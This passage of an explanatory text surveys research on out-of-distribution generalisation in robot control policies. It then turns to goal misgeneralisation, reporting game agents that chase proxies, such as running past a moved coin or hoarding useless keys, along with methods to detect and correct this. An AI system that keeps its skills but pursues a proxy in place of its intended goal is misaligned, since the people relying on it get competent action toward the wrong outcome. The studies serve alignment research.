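In each real-world test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it with a fixed sequence of 26 rotations and 17 flips, which is about as hard as solving it. Each policy had ten attempts.

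| Training ranges | Source of the face angles | Average steps completed | Reached half the sequence | Completed the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
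| Automatic, months, widest ranges | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. The policies that trained for months also had more computing power and went through several design changes, so only the first two rows isolate the effect of the ranges.

A simpler task, turning a block to a given orientation, gives clearer evidence. After equal training, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for the policy with hand-chosen ranges. In simulation they scored about the same, averaging 40.5 and 42.5 out of 50, respectively. Wider ranges therefore helped mainly on the real hand. This could be because the policy had learned either to estimate its environment or to move in a way that works in many environments.

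### A glove, a strap and a toy giraffe

Akkaya and colleagues also interfered with the real hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several rotations and flips in every case. They did not measure success rates in these trials, so it is unclear how much each disturbance reduced performance, or whether a policy without memory would have done as well.

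Some of the disturbances were partly familiar from training. A glove changes the hand's friction and surface shape, and the simulator had varied friction and some aspects of geometry. A poke is brief, and a policy can recover from it by responding to the cube's new position. The simulator had also used random neural networks to add disturbances that stood in for unmodelled physical effects. The strap is a better candidate for a feature that training left out, because it makes fingers move together. But a policy that keeps correcting its mistakes could turn the cube without representing the strap.

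### Erasing the policy's memory

Experiments in simulation tested the memory more directly. The policy had to flip the cube 50 times in each of 10,000 trials. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds. Trials in difficult environments tend to end early, which would make later flips look faster even if the policy learned nothing. To avoid this, Akkaya and colleagues calculated the times only from trials that reached 50 flips.

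They then erased the policy's memory after the 10th and 30th flips. Each time, the next flip took longer, and later flips got faster again. The physics had not changed, so the policy must have been using something in its memory, which a probe could not have shown. But the memory may also contain short-lived information, such as how fast the cube is turning, and losing that could slow the next flip too.

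In another version, the researchers kept the memory intact but drew new values for all the simulator's random parameters. Flips slowed down and then sped up again, and the policy failed more often than after a memory reset. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that it was still acting as suited the old physics. This is better evidence than the reset that the memory contains an estimate of the environment, because the short-lived information was still there. But the new values came from the training ranges, so recovering required only estimating values within those ranges.

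The researchers also disabled a random joint partway through a trial. The failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, but it stayed slightly above the rate in trials where a joint had been broken from the start, perhaps because the policy had already settled on an estimate or had had less time to learn about the broken joint. Even in the trials with a joint broken from the start, the policy did worse than with an intact hand.

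Of the three tests, the one with the broken joint comes closest to showing adaptation. But the simulator varied motor delays and backlash (play in the mechanism), so the policy may have treated a dead joint as a very sluggish one. One could check this by comparing its commands after the break with its commands when the same joint is only sluggish. If they matched even where a dead joint calls for different movements than a sluggish one, the policy would be projecting.

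### Reading the cube's size from the memory

Akkaya and colleagues also trained small networks to predict from the policy's memory whether a property of the environment was above or below its average. These networks had a hidden layer, so they could pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. At the start of a trial, their predictions were little better than chance. After a few seconds, accuracy was over 80% for the cube's size but only 50–60% for its mass.

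The policy may have kept little information about mass because it turned the Rubik's cube slowly and carefully, so mass didn't matter much. The policy for the block task tossed the block around, and its memory contained more information about mass.

Even the estimate of size was rough. In a finer test, the network chose among eight equal size ranges, each about 2 mm wide. Its uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2, the equivalent of narrowing a blind guess from eight ranges to four. In the block task, memories held more information about size when training had covered wider ranges. Accuracy rose from 68% for the policy with the narrowest training ranges to 83% for one with much wider ranges.

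These tests covered only properties that had varied in training, such as friction and size, so they cannot show how the memory responds to a strap or a broken joint.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

The estimate in the robot hand was mixed in with everything else in its memory, but Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, kept the estimate separate. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) is a method for training four-legged robots to walk. They used the A1, a 12 kg robot with 12 motors and sensors for its joints, tilt and foot contact with the ground, and did not use a camera.

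In the first phase of training, the simulator describes the environment with 17 numbers, e. Three give the mass and position of the load, twelve give the strength of each motor, and the others give the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder network μ compresses them into eight numbers, z. The policy π receives z together with the robot's current state x and its previous action, and chooses the next action:

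z = μ(e)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, z).

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so z comes to carry the information that helps the robot walk.

A real robot does not receive the 17 numbers, so the second phase trains another network, the adaptation module φ, to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑ = φ(recent states and actions).

Training minimises the squared distance between the module's estimate, ẑ, and the true z. The simulated robot walks using these estimates. They are poor at first, so the module also learns from the stumbles they cause. On the real robot, all the weights stay fixed. The module updates ẑ ten times a second, and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

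Eight numbers are enough because different parameters can have the same effect on the robot's movements. Kumar and colleagues explain that ẑ does not need to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action. The drawback is that a ẑ that works well does not show what conditions the robot has met.

In simulation, they compared the following policies, each with three training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run:

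| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| True z | 76.2% |
| Estimated z (RMA) | 73.5% |
| Trained to cope with every environment without z | 62.4% |
| Estimates all 17 parameters instead of z | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| Optimises z over repeated trial runs | 41.7% |

Switching off the module overstates its usefulness, because the remaining policy had learned to rely on z. The policy trained without z is a fairer comparison. Knowing the true z adds 13.8 percentage points over that policy, and RMA adds 11.1, or 80% of that gain.

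This mostly tested how well the policy could estimate parameters within the family it was trained on, because the test ranges were only slightly wider than the training ranges. Friction, for example, ranged from 0.05 to 4.5 in training and from 0.04 to 6.0 in testing. The harder part was estimating quickly, because the parameters changed at random about once every 100 steps, or once a second. These frequent changes also explain why the method that needed repeated trial runs did so badly.

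### The robot on real ground

The real tests went further beyond the simulator.

| Test | Success rate with RMA | What the simulator contained |
|---|---|---|
| Oiled plastic sheet, with plastic over the feet | 90% | Low friction |
| Memory foam mattress and uneven foam | 100% | No soft ground |
| Sand, mud and tall vegetation | 100% | No sinking ground or vegetation |
| 15 cm step down | 80% | Uneven ground |
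| Stairs on a hiking trail | 70% | No stairs |
| Piles of cement and pebbles | 80% | Uneven ground |
| 12 kg load | "High" | Loads up to 6 kg |

Kumar and colleagues ran only five trials for each indoor result, and stopped after two if a method failed badly, to protect the robot. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. Indoors, the robot did much worse without its adaptation module, and the manufacturer's own controller struggled on uneven foam and large steps. Outdoors, they tested only the full system, RMA, so those results don't show how much the module contributed beyond a sturdy walking policy.

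The 12 kg load is a clear case of extrapolation. In training, the heaviest total weight was 18 kg, 12 for the robot and 6 for its load. The weakest motors had 90% of normal strength, so carrying 18 kg with them was roughly like carrying 20 kg with normal ones, which corresponds to a load of 8 kg. If this rough calculation is right, no combination of mass and motor strength in training was equivalent to a 12 kg load. Either the module's estimates remained useful beyond the training range, or the policy compensated by pushing harder whenever the robot's joints fell short of their targets.

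### Oil and foam

After the robot began to slip on the oiled sheet, two of the eight numbers in ẑ changed. The robot's legs pushed with more torque, and its stride returned to roughly its earlier rhythm. The two numbers stayed at their new values while the surface was slippery. When the researchers threw a 5 kg bag onto the robot's back, two other numbers changed in a similar way.

These are good demonstrations of fast estimation, but neither requires the policy to go beyond the conditions it learned in training. Training included friction coefficients as low as 0.05, a twentieth of the value for rubber on concrete, so the range probably covered oiled plastic. The 5 kg load was certainly within the range of loads used in training.

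Foam is different because the simulated ground was uneven but never sank. None of the 17 parameters describes softness, so the encoder never learned a value of z for it. When the robot walks on foam, the module still produces eight numbers, which the policy has learned to treat as a description of firm ground. They might correspond to slippery ground with weak motors, for example. The module could also produce a combination that no firm ground produces, but the policy never learned a response to soft ground that such a combination could trigger.

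The policy therefore probably succeeded on foam through projection, perhaps helped by ordinary robustness. It responds to the robot's joints and foot contacts a hundred times a second, so it may not need a very good estimate. The estimate can also change within a stride. It might describe one kind of firm ground while a foot sinks and another while the foot pushes off, much as the cart controller can replace one false mass with another.

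Kumar and colleagues plotted ẑ for the oil and for the bag but not for the foam. In a more informative experiment, researchers would simulate soft ground, vary only its softness while keeping the 17 parameters fixed, and record ẑ. They would then search for the firm ground that produces the most similar ẑ, and make the robot walk on soft ground with ẑ frozen at the value from that firm ground. If it walked just as well and in the same way, treating foam as firm ground would be enough to explain its success. Training a policy with softness as an 18th parameter would show how much better the robot could do.

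The next step would be to change the task by adding a load to the robot, as with the 20 N push on the cart. The load would make the robot sink deeper into foam but not into slippery, firm ground. Suppose the two surfaces produced the same ẑ before the load was added. If the policy is projecting, its first loaded steps on the foam should suit firm ground, and only later steps should improve. If it has learned something about softness, it should adjust for the extra sinking immediately.

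### Falling back when the estimate is uncertain

One response to this limit is to stop using the estimate when it looks unreliable. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) builds this into a method similar to RMA and tests it on a simulated four-legged robot. A module makes several estimates of z from the same history, each with a different random input. It is trained to make these estimates nearly identical for familiar histories, and they should spread out for unfamiliar ones.

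The module then blends the average estimate, m, with a fixed vector z₀, which stands for "something unfamiliar":

ẑ = αm + (1 − α)z₀, with α = exp(−β max(V − δ, 0)).

V measures the spread of the estimates, δ is the spread that the designer tolerates, and β sets how quickly α falls once the spread exceeds δ. With δ = 0.1 and β = 10, for example, a spread of 0.05 gives α = 1, and the policy uses the estimate in full. A spread of 0.2 gives α = 0.37, and a spread of 0.5 gives α = 0.02, so the policy uses almost none of the estimate.

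To teach the policy what to do when it receives z₀, the researchers give it z₀ in some training environments and disturb the robot in ways chosen to make it fail. The policy learns cautious, sturdy behaviour that it can fall back on when the robot encounters unfamiliar physics.

A policy that falls back on cautious behaviour in unfamiliar conditions works much like an image classifier that can abstain, and has the same weakness. It would respond to foam, a strong wind and a damaged leg with the same caution instead of adapting to each.

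Another limitation is that GRAM can detect unfamiliar physics only when the physics makes the robot's recent movements unusual. If the module had data on the cart with friction only from pushes of 10 N, a familiar but wrong mass would explain the movements. The module's estimates would then be consistent, so α would stay at 1.

### Cars that were not in training

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) simplified RMA by combining its two training phases. In SPARC, a policy that is given the environment's parameters trains at the same time as one that must estimate them from recent history. The second policy controls the simulated car or robot during training, so it can learn to correct its own errors.

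The main test used the racing game Gran Turismo 7, which has about 500 cars. The researchers ranked the cars by how unusual their mass, dimensions, drive and other features were, then trained on the most ordinary 80% and tested on the rest. The table gives the share of unfamiliar cars with which each policy completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
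|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Observation and history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| RMA | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Observation and the car's true features | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

SPARC did best among the policies that were not given the car's features, although its lead was small on two of the tracks. The policy that was given them was the fastest on all three tracks with familiar cars, but with unfamiliar cars it surprisingly completed the fewest laps on two of the tracks.

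In a related experiment, SPARC also did slightly better than the policy with the true features, and Grooten and colleagues suggest that this is because SPARC could use the history. History can't be the whole explanation for the results with unfamiliar cars, because the policy that received only the current observation also beat the policy with the true features on the same two tracks. The true features seem to have hurt performance, probably because the network had never learned how to respond to such unusual values. An estimate from history may be safer because it describes an odd car as a familiar one that handles similarly, in which case projection was more useful here than accurate information.

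The related experiment varied the engine power and mass of a single car. Training covered 75% to 125% of the normal values, and testing covered 50% to 150%. Outside the training range, SPARC completed 99.9% of laps and RMA 99.2%, or about one failure in 960 for SPARC and eight in 960 for RMA. RMA failed mostly with light, powerful cars. But the policy that used only the current observation completed 98.8%, so most of these settings did not require an estimate.

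Training had varied mass and power. An update to the game was a better test of an unmodelled change, because it altered the physics in ways the researchers did not know. Under the new physics, SPARC failed to finish with fewer than 5% of the unfamiliar cars, while the policy with the true features failed with about 10%. SPARC was also only slightly slower than before. This is encouraging, but without knowing what the update changed, one can't tell whether SPARC adapted to the change or the change was too small to matter.

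### Estimating the properties of a real box

Grooten and colleagues did not test SPARC on a physical robot. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues tested estimates of this kind on a physical robot arm that pushed a box across a table to a target (*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, 2025). In the simulator, they varied the box's mass and its friction with the table and the tool. In a harder version, they also varied its centre of mass.

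One version of the estimator learned to output the simulator's true parameters, another learned to produce numbers that helped a second network predict the next state, and a third learned from the policy's own training loss. The comparison also included a policy with no estimate. Each method had three training runs, and each run had 60 real-world trials.

| Training of the estimator | Real success, even weight | Simulated success, shifted weight | Real success, shifted weight |
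|---|---|---|---|
| No estimator | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| True parameters | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Predicting the next state | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Policy's own loss | 78% | 59% | 31% |

For boxes with a shifted centre of mass, only the estimator that learned to predict the next state clearly helped on the real robot. The other two gave about the same success rates as no estimator, and lower average rewards, so Iannotta and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that policies with an estimate did better in every setting. The method that used the policy's own loss also varied widely between training runs, the best of which succeeded in 63% of real trials, twice the method's average.

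Predicting the next state may work better because the estimate then only has to capture how the box moves. A network trained to predict the true parameters has to separate mass from friction even where both slow the box in the same way. This explanation is tentative because there were only three training runs.

The real boxes weighed between 276 and 803 g, well within the simulated range of 100 to 1,000 g. Yet with a shifted centre of mass, the best method's success rate fell from 78% in simulation to 48% on the real robot. The drop was probably due to something other than mass, such as a difference between the box's actual contact with the table and the simulator's model of it. The estimators had learned only from simulated pushes, so they could represent such a difference only as a change in the parameters they were trained to estimate.

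### Learning new dynamics from real flights

Real data can add to the learned family after deployment, if the robot continues to train. Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, did this with a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. They started with a standard physical model of the aircraft and trained a network to predict what the model got wrong:

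next state = physical model(state, action) + correction(state, action, z).

As in RMA, an encoder estimates z from recent states and actions, but here z is learned from real flights rather than simulator parameters. Nobody labels the flights as windy or calm. The same z has to explain several movements from one stretch of flight, so it comes to represent whatever was affecting the aircraft at the time.

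For the cart with friction, the physical model would be a = F/2, and the correction would be −2 m/s² whenever z indicates the brake. With this correction, a controller would no longer have to model a brake as a heavier load.

The policy then learns in a simulator built from the corrected model, with a different random value of z in each episode. Training also pushes the values of z from real flights towards a standard Gaussian distribution, so random draws from that distribution tend to produce realistic conditions. The aircraft then flies again to collect more data, and the cycle repeats.

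This arrangement has a fast response and a slow one. The fast response estimates the current conditions within the family the model has learned, which now includes wind. When the wind changed to a direction the model had already learned, the aircraft recovered in about one second, with no change to the model's weights. A method that fitted a new correction each time took about five seconds.

The slow response changes the weights. As the aircraft repeatedly flew a figure of eight in intermittent wind, its average error fell from about 41 cm to about 9 cm. The researchers also cut one of its propellers, damage that the original model did not include. The error fell from 52 cm to 24 cm after two rounds of training, and eventually to 12 cm.

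The aircraft with the cut propeller is the clearest case of adaptation among these robots, because the original model had no term for the damage and the correction came from flights with the damaged aircraft. This adaptation was slower than the one-second recovery from a familiar wind, and the aircraft had to keep flying poorly while it collected the data.

Xing and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one, which also changes weights during deployment but fits a new correction each time. Under large disturbances, their method had 66% less error when hovering and 53% less when following a path. They tested each setting five times. Both methods can learn an effect that no simulator contained, but the earlier one has to relearn it whenever conditions change, while theirs can recognise a condition that returns.

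The correction, like the flexible functions O'Hagan studied, may be wrong at speeds and in manoeuvres that the recorded flights didn't include. The cart's correction of −2 m/s² also holds at 30 N because the friction is constant, but the effect of a damaged propeller probably depends on how fast it spins. So an aircraft that has learned to fly gentle figures of eight with a cut propeller might still fail in a sharp turn.

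## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal

The robots in the previous section had a clear task and faced mostly changes in physics. A policy can also fail under familiar physics because training left its task ambiguous. If two features always occur together in training, a policy can follow either one and earn the same reward. Only an environment that separates them shows which one it learned to follow.

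### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well game-playing agents handle new levels. (An agent is a system that acts in an environment according to its policy.) The agent's character starts at the far left, and a coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle between them ends the level. The coin is the only source of reward.

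Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which a coin was always next to the wall at the right end. The agents had no memory and chose each move from the current image. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

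Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. An agent that has lost its skills also earns little reward, but it behaves differently. In a talk on this work, they give the example of an agent that receives images with the wrong contrast. Losing skills is the less harmful failure, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can bring about outcomes that an incompetent one could not.

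An agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A blind policy that chose at random between running right and two other rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The difference is too large to be chance over so many levels, but it doesn't show that the agent was looking for the coin, because an agent that avoids obstacles gets further and so passes more coins. In one level, the trained agent had the coin in view behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

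For a fairer comparison, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents touched the real coin more often than that, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat, though much less than the direction of travel did.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents skipped the coin far less often in testing. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in the level, even though most of those positions were outside the training range. Running to the end no longer always earned the reward, so the agents learned to follow the coin itself.

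### Why the reward cannot tell the goals apart

In the original training levels, every attempt would earn the same total under a reward function that gives 10 points for touching the coin as under one that gives 10 points for reaching the right end. The training algorithm, PPO, makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. It has no other information about the goal, so it would make the same changes to the network's weights under either function. Training on more levels of the same kind would not separate the two goals.

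Something other than the reward must therefore determine which feature the policy follows. Langosco and colleagues expect policies to learn a substitute goal, or proxy, when it is simpler for the network to represent than the intended goal or is rewarded more often. Moving right is probably easier to learn than finding a small coin and working out how to reach it.

When 2% of the levels have a randomly placed coin, the reward only slightly favours seeking the coin over running to the end. If an agent that always runs to the end misses 40% of these coins, it loses the reward in 0.8% of all levels. Randomising 2% of the levels was enough to change the agents' behaviour in CoinRun, but similar shares were not enough in some other games.

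Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without any reward from the new levels, using ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company where two of them work. ACE compared images from 50 new levels with the training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person could then pick the right one from two pictures. An agent trained on the chosen function collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, and one trained on the average of both functions did so in 65.42%. ACE could detect the ambiguity, but a person had to resolve it because nothing in the training data showed which goal was intended. The comparison with the standard agent favours ACE, because ACE learned from levels with moved coins and the standard agent had never seen any.

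### Mazes, keys and chests

In another game from Langosco and colleagues, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. How much variety an agent needs in training evidently differs from game to game.

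In another maze experiment, which had no misleading location, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Colour took priority over shape, as in the video models. Neither choice is wrong in itself, because training never specified whether colour or shape mattered.

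An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that matches the intended goal imperfectly. In one game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

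### Habits that create their own correlations

In these games, the designers built the correlation into the levels. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, showed that an agent can also create one through its own behaviour. They call this policy confounding.

In the main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the right goal, loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for every step. It always sees its location and can remember earlier observations, including the signal.

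Suppose the agent learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals the signal, so the agent no longer needs to remember it. Arriving at the green goal always earns 1 point, but only because the agent keeps to this habit. If something else moved the agent there, the signal would be purple half the time and the average reward would be 0.

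To break the habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. An agent that relies only on its location then walks to the wrong goal. Agents trained with PPO improved on the icy maze at first, then got worse as they settled into their two paths. They had apparently learned to use the signal, then lost that ability when they no longer needed it.

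The agent could have crossed between the paths in the original maze too, without the ice. Such a crossing was out of distribution only because the trained agent almost never made one. So besides checking that the training levels are varied, one would have to check what the agent did in them.

The algorithm mattered because PPO learns only from the current policy's recent attempts, while DQN, another reinforcement learning algorithm, learns from a store of earlier experience. DQN performed optimally with and without the ice when the store held the last 100,000 steps. When it held only the last 10,000, DQN got worse on the ice because nearly all the stored attempts came from the settled policy.

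More varied behaviour also helped. The small store was sufficient if DQN kept taking 10% of its actions at random. PPO stopped getting worse on the ice when random actions replaced 20% of its own in training. But random actions were not enough in a game where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door. In training, the agent always started at the same end of a corridor, so being near the door meant that it had the key. In the test, it started near the door without the key.

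These are very small environments, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often policy confounding occurs in realistic ones.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training history predicts which features a policy follows, using 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many then had a second stage of training with another object. Some also trained with a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

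The tests used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. Each possible pair of objects formed one test environment, for a total of 276. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times in each environment and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a larger difference meaning a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training never rewarded the agents for choosing between such pairs, so it gave them no reason to be this consistent.

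Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the most influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross mostly chose crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond mostly chose red objects. Langosco and colleagues found that colour had more influence than shape, but they used a different network and tested only one pair of objects. A single test of this kind therefore doesn't reliably show what agents generally prefer.

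Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds. This makes sense because the red cross was often the only object in the second stage, so still preferring blue diamonds didn't hurt the agent's performance.

The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature, because the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning of the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a stronger preference for red, and a much weaker one for crosses, than an agent trained only on a red cross.

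Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten adjustable numbers, w. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's colour and shape, and S is a matrix that sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. An agent facing objects a and b reaches a with probability exp(vₐ)/(exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

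The method then simulates training by adjusting w at each stage to make reaching the goal more likely, with a term that keeps the agent from becoming completely certain. If the goal is the only object and the simulation runs long enough, w moves to the nearest point where the goal has a fixed target value.

A simplified example shows how this reproduces the main findings. Suppose the target value is 4, every feature starts at 0, and the agent learns all features equally fast and never confuses them. Training on a red cross then raises red and cross to 2 each. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red starts at 2, so the red cross needs only 2 more, and red and cross gain 1 each.

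| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The diamond keeps its value, red gains value, and the cross gains less than it would have alone. Reversing the order swaps the values of the cross and the diamond.

The full method has 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted to the choices of many agents. The next table compares it with simpler versions. Error is the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted choices. The first error column is for agents left out of the fitting. For the second, the researchers fitted the method to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the method predicted the favourite, for agents it had been fitted to.

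| Method | Error, new agents | Error, one stage to two | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Does not allow for confusion between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | None, as it never picks a favourite |

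The last training stage alone is not enough to predict an agent's behaviour. The order of the stages adds little overall, although it mattered in particular cases. When Brown and Young left out the times an agent reached neither object, prediction accuracy fell to 79.0% for the full method and 71.7% for the version that uses only the last stage.

On these data, any method that adds separate values for colour and shape has an error of at least 0.125. Latent policy gradients has an error of 0.151 when fitted to all the agents, which is about 89% of the way from the error of predicting equal probabilities to that minimum.

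The method needs data on how similar agents behave out of distribution before it can predict the behaviour of a new one. Its parameters for green came from tests in which agents chose between green and other objects, although green was never a goal. It would have no basis for predicting the response to a feature that was in none of the tests. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze. Real goals may not divide as neatly into separate features as coloured shapes do.

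### Whether these policies have goals

"Goal" may be too strong a word for what these agents learned. A rule such as "run right and jump over anything in the way" would produce much of the CoinRun agent's behavior without any representation of the end of the level. The agent that tried to collect pictures of keys also seems to have been following a visual cue, since those pictures were no use as keys.

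An experiment on the CoinRun agent's network further supports the objection. The network has two outputs, the policy and a critic that estimates future reward. In a test on 950 images, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The policy and the critic had learned to follow different features, neither of which was the coin, so it is hard to say which feature would be the agent's goal.

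Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour alone. They compare two explanations of an agent's path. In one, the agent pursues some goal from a list of possible goals. In the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. Each explanation gives the observed path a probability, averaged over all the goals or all the rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable under the goal explanation.

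On a small grid, this definition worked as intended. Paths that led to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the only goals on the list were squares of the grid. They acknowledge that in larger environments, a list of goals is hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes impossible.

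The mazes are better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than CoinRun. The mouse often has to move away from the corner of an unfamiliar maze before it can reach it, and a mouse following a rule such as "go up and right" would get stuck. A similar test in CoinRun would be a level where the only route to the right-hand end starts with a long detour to the left. If the agent took the detour, "reach the end" would describe its behaviour better than "run right".

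An agent that pursues the wrong goal might not plan or represent that goal internally, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim that it does. We can predict that an agent will run past a coin just by knowing which feature it follows. If we say the agent has a goal, we also predict that it will find new ways to reach the same result when the usual way is blocked.

### Training on the levels where the policy does worst

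If a few levels with a moved coin can correct a policy, a training method could find such levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) does this using regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the policy gets. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, while minimax regret training minimises the policy's regret on whichever mix of levels makes that regret largest.

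Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that maximizes the proxy reward can lose at least a certain amount of the intended reward on that level. They prove a theorem about each kind of training, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. The theorems allow for a small shortfall, ε, because real training never finds the exact optimum.

For ordinary training, if the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, some policy is within ε of the best average reward in training but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and a policy that pursues the proxy loses 0.5 in each of them. Its average loss is 0.005 in training, but rises to 0.45 if 90% of levels are distinguishing after deployment. The theorem shows that training can end with such a policy, but not that this is likely.

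For minimax regret, any policy within ε of the optimum is also within ε of the best average reward on every mix of the same levels. This is because the policy can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have no regret on any level, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε even on the worst mix. The policy in the example would not qualify, because an adversary that chooses the mix could select only distinguishing levels and make its regret 0.5.

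The minimax regret guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and if the reward in those levels is correct. Minimax regret therefore adds the missing feature to training rather than teaching the policy to adapt to features that training left out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three games on a 15 × 15 grid. Domain randomisation, which here means drawing levels from a fixed mix, produced the intended behaviour only when the mix contained a fairly large share of distinguishing levels.

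| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so these thresholds don't carry over from one game to another.

One adversary, a form of prioritised level replay, stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also made small changes to the stored levels to create similar ones. With cheese in the corner, both produced the intended behaviour when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did best when it was given the value of the highest possible reward in each level. It then produced the intended behaviour in all three games at every nonzero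 share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

That highest reward is usually unknown, so the adversaries had to estimate it from the best result an agent had ever achieved in the level. This estimate failed in the keys-and-chests game. If a level allows three chests to be opened but the agent has never opened more than one, then when it opens one again, the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is two chests. The adversary then skips one of the levels the agent most needs to practise. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse in this game than domain randomisation.

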